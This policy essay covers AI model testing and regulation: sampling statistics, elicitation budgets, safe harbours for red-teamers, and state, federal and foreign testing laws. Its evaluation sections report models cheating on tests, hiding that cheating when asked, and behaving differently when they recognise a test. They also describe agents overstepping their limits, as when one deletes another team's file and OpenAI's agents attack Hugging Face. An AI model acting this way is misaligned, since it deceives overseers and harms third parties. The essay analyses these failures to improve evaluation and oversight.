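Some useful tests don't involve an audit contract. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a company would notice a criminal splitting a cyberattack into harmless-looking requests from several accounts. She has to open the accounts and behave like the criminal, which probably breaks the company's terms of service. If she asks permission first, the company may treat her accounts differently and spoil the test.

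Researchers in this position risk losing their accounts or being sued. SB 813 and AB 1405 do not protect them. The EU's Code of Practice protects some of them, but only from retaliation by companies that have signed it.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a "safe harbour", a rule that would protect researchers who test in good faith from lawsuits and account suspensions. In return, researchers would have to report problems responsibly, avoid taking or misusing sensitive data, and follow established good practice. They would have to show that they had met these conditions, so a hacker could not escape punishment merely by claiming to be a researcher.

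Many companies already publish rules that invite outsiders to look for ordinary security flaws, and an AI developer could do the same for tests of its models without waiting for a law. That would help researchers now, but the company would write the rules and could change them after an embarrassing discovery.

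## What test results can and cannot show

The value of an audit depends on the quality of the tests, even when the auditor has full access and no conflict of interest. The same is true of a legal duty to test. Suppose a law requires a developer to test whether its model helps people make weapons. If the developer asks ten obvious questions and the model refuses to answer any of them, the developer has obeyed the law but learned very little about how the model would respond to someone who asked more cleverly.

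### How many trials a claim needs

If a model passes 300 independent trials without failing, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 1%, but the rate could still be above zero. A model that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%.

The general formula comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05, where p is the failure rate and n is the number of trials. When p is small, p is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

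| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 3 million | About one in a million |

At one trial per second, three million trials take about 35 days. That is feasible for short questions, but not for tasks that take an AI agent hours. Whether a developer needs so many trials depends on how bad a failure would be and how often people use the model. At ten million requests a day, a model would fail ten times if its failure rate were one in a million and 100,000 times if it were 1%.

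The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and attackers violate both assumptions. The security start-up Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to get round models' safeguards. In November 2026, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. The 4,508 participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, nearly all participants should have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 did. Some people probably made few attempts, but skill must matter too, and a test by unskilled attackers could miss what a skilled one would find.

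### Writing a pass mark into a rule

China's standard requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of 300 dangerous questions, so one that refuses 285 passes. But the result depends partly on which questions the tester draws. A chatbot that would refuse 93% of all such questions has about a 10% chance of passing, and one that would refuse 96% has about a 15% chance of failing. If the provider could draw new questions after each failure, the first chatbot would have roughly a 40% chance of passing within five attempts.

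Lawmakers could instead require the developer to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. Three hundred trials without a failure would be just enough. After one failure the developer would need about 475 trials in total, and after two about 630. Such a rule puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, which is reasonable because the developer can reduce the uncertainty by running more trials. The rule would also have to fix the number of trials in advance, or developers could stop testing as soon as the results were favourable. The EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems choose both the number of trials and the threshold.

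### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. Better instructions help, and so does allowing the model more tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. One of AISI's simulated networks, called "The Last Ones", would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into. AISI found that no model could do it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported that every model lacked the ability.

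Across a wider set of tests, AISI and the security company Irregular also found that models solve more tasks when they can use more tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand recent models. According to the news site The Decoder, about 8% of the hacking tasks in AISI's research were solvable only with more than 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million. On software tasks, success rates rose by about 25% when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

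A fixed test budget cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most to a regulator. If a developer's safety framework forbids releasing a model that can break into a well-defended network, the developer could pass its own test by ending it early. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a serious effort to elicit the model's capabilities, but officials would have to look at the test budget to judge whether the developer made one.

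Tests can also be too easy. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in one AISI test suite, even with only 2.5 million tokens. The longest task would take a human expert 12 hours, so the suite could not measure how quickly the models' reliability would fall on tasks longer than that.

### Testing a different version

In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, in LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote on anonymous answers. It came second, while the version Meta had released for download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. A chat ranking has no legal force, but a safety test would be just as misleading if it were run on a different version from the one released.

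Testers sometimes have good reasons to use a version other than the released one. Testing a model without safeguards shows what someone who stole the weights could do with it, while testing the released product shows what an ordinary customer could do, so neither result can replace the other. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide that government AI institutes published in July 2026, tells evaluators to record whether safeguards were on. It also warns that companies hosting the same model may serve it with materially different capabilities, for example because one compresses the model to save money. A law that requires a developer to test "the model" should therefore also require the developer to identify the version, settings and host tested.

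### Test conditions that differ from use

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, and cheating can make it look more capable. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes how the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and checked every record of what they did. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. Without those passes, the rate was 26.1%. A real target, such as a hospital's network, has no published solution, so the higher figure overstates what the models could do in a real attack.

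The strictest instructions not to cheat cut the models' cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still had passes that involved cheating, and four cheated more under some of the instructions.

Earlier checks by NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of records from the same benchmark, compared with Dreadnode's 37.1%. The two figures are hard to compare because NIST counted all attempts, while Dreadnode counted only passes. NIST also warned that its figures showed what its tool had detected and should not be read as absolute claims about any model.

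AISI found cheating in all of its capability tests (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). Constantin (2026) adds in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the five models in AISI's hacking tests did not admit to cheating when asked. A score alone could easily mislead regulators, so they should ask whether anyone read the records behind it. They should also not simply discard the runs in which a model cheated. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to beat a hacking test, the public learned more about the risks from the attack than it would have from the agents' score.

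### Signs that a model recognises a test

Developers report that models sometimes recognise tests. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated that in about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated tests, the model's output expressed suspicion that it was being tested. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently with real users, but such a remark alone does not prove that it would.

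A model that makes no such remarks may still have recognised the test. In August 2026, Transluce reported that models adapted their behaviour to whoever they believed was asking. Krywko writes that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer people from AI companies more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said such signs were no longer visible in newer models and that "we don't really know how to solve it as a field."

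Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, wants auditors to sample how a model behaves when nothing in its input suggests it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that sampling ordinary use does not reveal new problems before they happen. Tests before release and monitoring afterwards have different weaknesses, which is a good reason for a law to require both.

### Gray Swan's comparison of cheating rates

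Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, has 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through the same 25 scenarios, calculated the share of runs in which each model cheated, and averaged the shares. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

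| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A regulator could safely conclude that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more often on these tasks than GPT-6.2 Astra does, because chance could not plausibly explain so large a difference. It could also conclude that low rates are achievable, so a developer whose model cheated in half the runs would have trouble arguing that nobody knows how to build a model that cheats less.

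Small differences are much less informative. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of either GPT-6.2 Sol or Gemini 4 Neon. Opus 5.5 would pass a rule that allowed at most 5%, even though its true rate could be higher.

The regulator also could not conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra is safe. An average of 0.8% across the 25 scenarios might mean that it cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the others. A company whose work resembled that scenario would then see cheating much more often than the average suggests. Even if a model never cheated in any of the 25, the regulator could not rule out cheating in up to about 12% of similar scenarios, based on the rule of three. The ranking of models also depends on which behavior is tested. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that attackers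 had hidden in the material an agent reads.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but a regulator that wanted to rely on the test would need to see the questions to judge whether they measure the right thing. Faisal reports that Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

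### Attempts to standardise evaluation

CAISI currently publishes little about individual models, but it has written guidance on how to test them. In January 2026 it released a draft on automated benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer grades. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In another publication, on statistics, NIST used results from 22 models on three benchmarks to show how evaluators can estimate uncertainty more efficiently and tell how difficult each question is.

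On 24 November, NIST asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability that a model gives a person, compared with a tool such as an ordinary internet search. It is closer to what a regulator wants to know about weapons than a benchmark score is, but measuring it usually means recruiting people and comparing their performance with and without the model.

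NIST also tests models through its AI Technology Evaluation programme, launched in July, which uses data the models have not seen before. It initially covers models that process images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. In October the company Scale published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks and the first from its partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

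Nine countries and the EU cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later renamed it to reflect its focus on measurement. The UK coordinates it, and China is not a member. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is its first guide to best practice. It tells outside evaluators to:

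- decide what they want to measure before choosing a test
- adjust their methods on one set of questions and report results from another
- check automated grading against human judgement
- report the uncertainty in their results
- look for cheating, and report any signs that the model recognised the test

An evaluator who tunes the instructions on the same questions used for the final score could make a model look better than it is. The guide calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

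The guide leaves out most of the harder cases, including attacks on safeguards, AI agents, a model's tendency to misbehave, and studies of uplift. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so a regulator given a sound score would still have to decide what it meant. The network plans to turn to agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

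### Whether law should wait for better tests

The industry groups that opposed California's registry of auditors wanted clear standards to come before any duty to be audited. Current science gives that position some support. In February 2026, the AISI account of the network's discussions said that how to evaluate whole AI systems, as opposed to models, was an open question. A law that specified today's tests could also quickly become useless. If a statute had required AISI's hacking suite, the newest models would already score near the top of its scale. Worse, passing a poor test could reassure people who would otherwise have been careful.

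The argument for a legal duty is that voluntary guidance gives developers little reason to pay for larger test budgets or thousands of extra trials, particularly if the results might delay a release. A legal duty also creates customers for good tests, and companies keep releasing models while lawmakers wait. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports a growing consensus among experts and governments that evaluation falls short and must be fixed promptly. To avoid locking in current methods, Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires tests that reflect "the state of the art", so the duty becomes stricter as methods improve. However, developers and officials can disagree about what the state of the art is.

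Regulators have little reason to wait for the science of testing to improve before they require reporting. Developers can already disclose how many trials they ran, the budget for them, the model version and the safeguards in place, and they can keep the records for an auditor. Waiting is easier to justify for pass marks on dangerous abilities such as hacking, because there is still no agreed threshold. A regulator could set provisional limits in guidance and revise them as tests improve, but developers would then be less certain which models they could sell.

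## How voluntary practices become law, and how requirements are withdrawn

Lawmakers who want AI companies to test their products usually take something that a few companies already do and require it, reward it or write it into contracts. They have also dropped several requirements, some before any company had to comply.

### From company policy to state law

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, describing tests for dangerous abilities and the safeguards the company would need before developing more capable models. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, companies in Seoul promised to produce frameworks, and in September 2025 California's SB 53 made these frameworks a legal requirement for the largest developers.

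The content changed little in those two years, but a company that ignores its framework now risks a fine as well as embarrassment. A requirement copied from existing practice is easy to defend, because developers can hardly call it impossible when they already do it. But the law also keeps the weaknesses of the practice, including that each company still chooses its own thresholds.

Practices also spread between companies before lawmakers take them up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that applicants may praise a practice just to look like a good fit, which would mislead other companies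 about how much it matters. Applicants can also only praise what they can see, so a published policy probably spreads faster than careful testing done in private.

Laws in turn shape voluntary documents. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a voluntary governance framework designed to fit the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

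The practice of having evaluators work inside AI companies could also go from voluntary to legally required, and faster. METR began its study at Anthropic in August 2026. By early December, Amodei had asked Congress to require such evaluators and a California lawmaker had introduced AB 1, but neither proposal is law yet.

### A legal defence in Texas

Texas rewards companies for following a standard. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The Act does not require private companies to test their AI systems, but a company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through testing, including red-teaming. A company that discovers a violation through an internal review can also avoid liability if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for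 generative AI or another recognised framework.

Suppose a manager at the ranking tool's supplier secretly sets the tool to mark down applicants from one ethnic group. If the supplier's next bias test exposes the change, the supplier can use the test in its defence. If the supplier never tests and a rejected applicant discovers the change, it has no such defence, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $200,000 for a violation that the supplier cannot correct.

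The defence has little value because it removes little liability. Under the Act, unequal results alone do not prove intent, so a supplier whose tool unintentionally produces an impact ratio of 0.75 has not broken this law and needs no defence. An earlier version of the bill would have put broad duties on companies that build or use high-risk AI, and a defence against those duties would have been much more valuable.

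The Act refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile, so if NIST rewrites the profile on White House instructions, the standard for Texas companies will change without a vote in Texas.

### Federal cases on untested and overstated AI

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices without an AI-specific law. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, and that staff had followed, searched or accused innocent customers as a result. In a December 2023 settlement, Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years, and to test any similar systems it used later.

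That duty to test applied only to Rite Aid, but the case showed other retailers that careless use of an untested system could itself be illegal. The FTC's case against Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text, concerned a false claim instead. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but according to the FTC, independent testing found 53% on general text, close to the 50% a coin toss would score if half the texts were AI-written. A 2025 order bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

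The Workado order requires evidence to make claims about a product but not to sell it, so a company that advertises no accuracy figure has less to fear. The FTC can also cancel its orders. In December 2025 it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, after the White House told it to review orders that might burden AI. A company that infers its duties from past FTC cases therefore has to guess whether the next commissioners will agree with them.

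### Supervisors that already check a sector

A company that sells AI for detecting strokes on brain scans needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because the software is a medical device. It usually has to show that its product is as safe and effective as one already on the market. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes to the software. The company can then make those changes without a new application if it runs the tests in the plan and meets the targets. The FDA thus agrees to a pass mark in advance, which general AI laws seldom provide for.

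This route depends on which systems the supervisor decides to check. In January 2026 the FDA used guidance, which did not need a new law, to leave more of the software that advises doctors outside its checks.

US bank supervisors have dealt with similar questions for longer. Guidance from 2011 called for each model to be tested by someone who had not built it, and examiners could press a bank that neglected this. It is less clear how well such methods suit newer AI. In July 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee published 54 questions about AI in finance, including how banks manage the risks of their models, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026).

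### Conditions set by buyers and insurers

Governments can also require tests of the AI they buy. A White House memo of April 2025 told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to write an assessment of its effects. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the AI, though a senior official in each agency can grant waivers. A supplier selling such a system to an agency will usually have to provide some of the evidence.

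The memo kept much of a 2024 Biden-era memo, even though President Trump had revoked Biden's main order on AI. One likely reason is that the duties fall on the government, so companies had less cause to lobby against them.

Insurers could also require tests, but some are moving towards excluding AI from their policies instead. Faegre Drinker reports that Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2025 and is considering more for AI agents. If exclusions become common, companies may have to buy separate cover for AI, and the insurers that sell it would want to see test results.

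### The 2023 executive order

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department how they protected the models and to share the results of their red-teaming. The order set no pass mark and did not require outside testers, but it gave the government a legal right to see results that companies could otherwise keep private.

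President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for quarterly reports but had not finished it. A finished rule would have taken longer to repeal, because an agency normally has to consult the public first. State laws on frontier developers now use the order's threshold of 10^26.

### California's SB 1047

California lawmakers passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and from 2026 it would have required their developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance. Fines for violations that caused serious harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30% for repeat violations. A developer that spent $1 billion on that computing power could have been fined up to $100 million for a first violation, compared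 with a limit of $1 million in Illinois.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After it was amended, Anthropic thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law based on a model's size and cost could miss dangerous smaller models and give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts for advice, which led to SB 53. That law has no audit clause, but Illinois adopted an audit clause less than two years after the veto.

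### Canada's AI bill

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022, would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems. A minister who had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation could have ordered an audit, including one by an independent auditor at the company's expense. Auditing only on suspicion would have cost less than auditing every company each year, but the minister would have needed another way to spot problems.

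Critics complained that the bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. The bill was still in committee when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, and it lapsed. In September 2023 the government had introduced a voluntary code for generative AI to cover the period until the law took effect, and the code remained in place after the bill lapsed.

### Colorado's AI Act

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI. The law would have required companies that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with "reservations", according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

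Many in the technology industry said Colorado's 2024 AI Act would drive companies away from the state, according to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Lawmakers postponed the Act from February to June 2026, and it also faced a challenge in federal court, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes. On 14 May 2026, weeks before the new start date, Governor Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The 2024 Act will never take effect, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms.

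Colorado's replacement law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It focuses on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. The law applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision, so employers may argue about that phrase much as New York employers argue about "substantially assists".

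A right to human review may help a rejected applicant more than a yearly assessment she would never have seen. But someone reviewing one rejection cannot easily tell whether the tool rejects women more often than men. The old law would have required the employer to look for such patterns.

### Federal preemption

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported Amodei's objection that AI was advancing too fast for a ten-year ban. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

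In December 2025 President Trump tried to limit state AI laws by executive order. Among other things, he directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would replace state rules. Crowell & Moring doubts that such a standard would survive in court unless Congress had clearly given the commission that power. EPIC goes further, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

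Congress clearly has the power, and in June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would use it. The draft, described earlier, would require large frontier developers to retain a licensed auditor every six months. In exchange, it would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

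The freeze would probably suspend the laws on frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois. New York City's law on hiring tools might survive, because it regulates employers' use of AI rather than its development. A freeze from mid-2027 to mid-2030 would cover the first two years of Illinois audits. Developers would face federal audits twice as often during that time, so states would mainly lose the freedom to go further, as California may do with AB 1.

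The November 2026 elections have made preemption without federal safety rules less likely. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and their leaders want a law that addresses public fears about AI (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Any bill could still face a presidential veto (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*), so a compromise might combine federal testing with some preemption. Until Congress acts, state laws stay in force unless a court blocks them.

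### Proposals for federal testing

AI companies have published several plans. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed outside evaluation of models, with no power to block their release. Eight days later Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a release. The company also wanted compulsory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, compares the two plans and notes that most of what OpenAI's plan needs, including assessors and definitions of thresholds, does not exist yet.

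In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded testing body based on FINRA, the organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Companies could submit models voluntarily at first, but passing the tests might later become a condition of release in the United States. Hassabis argued that the sudden export controls on Anthropic's models had shown the need for predictable procedures. Faegre Drinker adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly helped develop a similar plan.

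Amodei's essay of 30 November proposes a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and measures to slow frontier AI development as a whole. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also stop a company from training or releasing a model. Amodei argues that some companies will not comply unless the law requires it.

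Amodei also wants federal rules to serve mainly as a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, though he would accept federal preemption in areas such as deepfakes.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, says Amodei's plan amounts to regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules for their own benefit. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that smaller companies could not.

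This objection is stronger when smaller companies have to comply. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of annual revenue from a company at Illinois's $500 million threshold, but 5% from a company with $20 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October Sacks objected to a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, because it would cover models above 10^25 operations and eventually much smaller companies.

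The criticism of fixed thresholds has merit. Even with a threshold of 10^26 operations, the number of covered models could rise from a handful in mid-2026 to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to projections that Crowell & Moring cites. Lawmakers could protect start-ups by applying the rules only to companies above a minimum level of revenue or research spending. But that could exempt a small company that releases a dangerous model.

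Amodei's positions on state laws and lawsuits are evidence against the charge that Anthropic wants rules mainly for its own protection. A company with that motive would probably ask for preemption and immunity, which would help it more than extra audits would. Still, Anthropic already has outside evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a rival that has none.

Other critics want regulation but do not want AI companies to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. That timing gives lawmakers good reason to write the details themselves, especially the rules on who chooses the evaluators and what they may publish, though it does not show that the proposals are wrong.

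### What the cases have in common

Any pattern in so few cases is an inference, and other explanations are possible.

| Requirement | What happened | Who was covered | Position of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks (California) | In force | Largest developers | Divided, with Anthropic in favour |
| Yearly audit (Illinois) | Starts in 2028 | Largest developers | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour |
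| Yearly audit (SB 1047) | Vetoed | Developers of the most expensive models | Mostly opposed |
| Reports to government (2023 order) | Revoked | Developers of the largest models | Divided |
| Risk duties (Canada) | Lapsed | High-impact systems in many sectors | Divided |
| Risk duties (Colorado) | Replaced before they started | Companies using AI for important decisions | Mostly opposed |

The two requirements that survived had support from at least one leading developer and covered only a few companies. Narrow coverage was not enough by itself, because SB 1047 and the 2023 order were also narrow and neither survived. Industry support seems to matter more, but companies may support laws because those laws require little of them. OpenAI, for example, opposed SB 1047 but supported the Illinois audit requirement, which carries far smaller fines.

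Cost probably mattered as well. Large developers already had safety frameworks, whereas Colorado's law would have created new work for thousands of ordinary businesses. Incidents explain less of the lawmaking than one might expect. The governor of Illinois signed the audit law on 6 July 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The attack came before AB 1 and Amodei's autumn proposals, but VandeHei and Allen note that Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

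Politics unrelated to testing also played a part. A new president revoked the 2023 order, and Canada's bill lapsed during a wider political crisis.

A long wait before a law takes effect gives opponents time to change it. Colorado originally set its law to take effect about 21 months after signing, and EU lawmakers used the AI Omnibus to postpone duties they had adopted two years earlier. Illinois has left 18 months before its first audits, and Congress or state lawmakers could change the requirement in that time.
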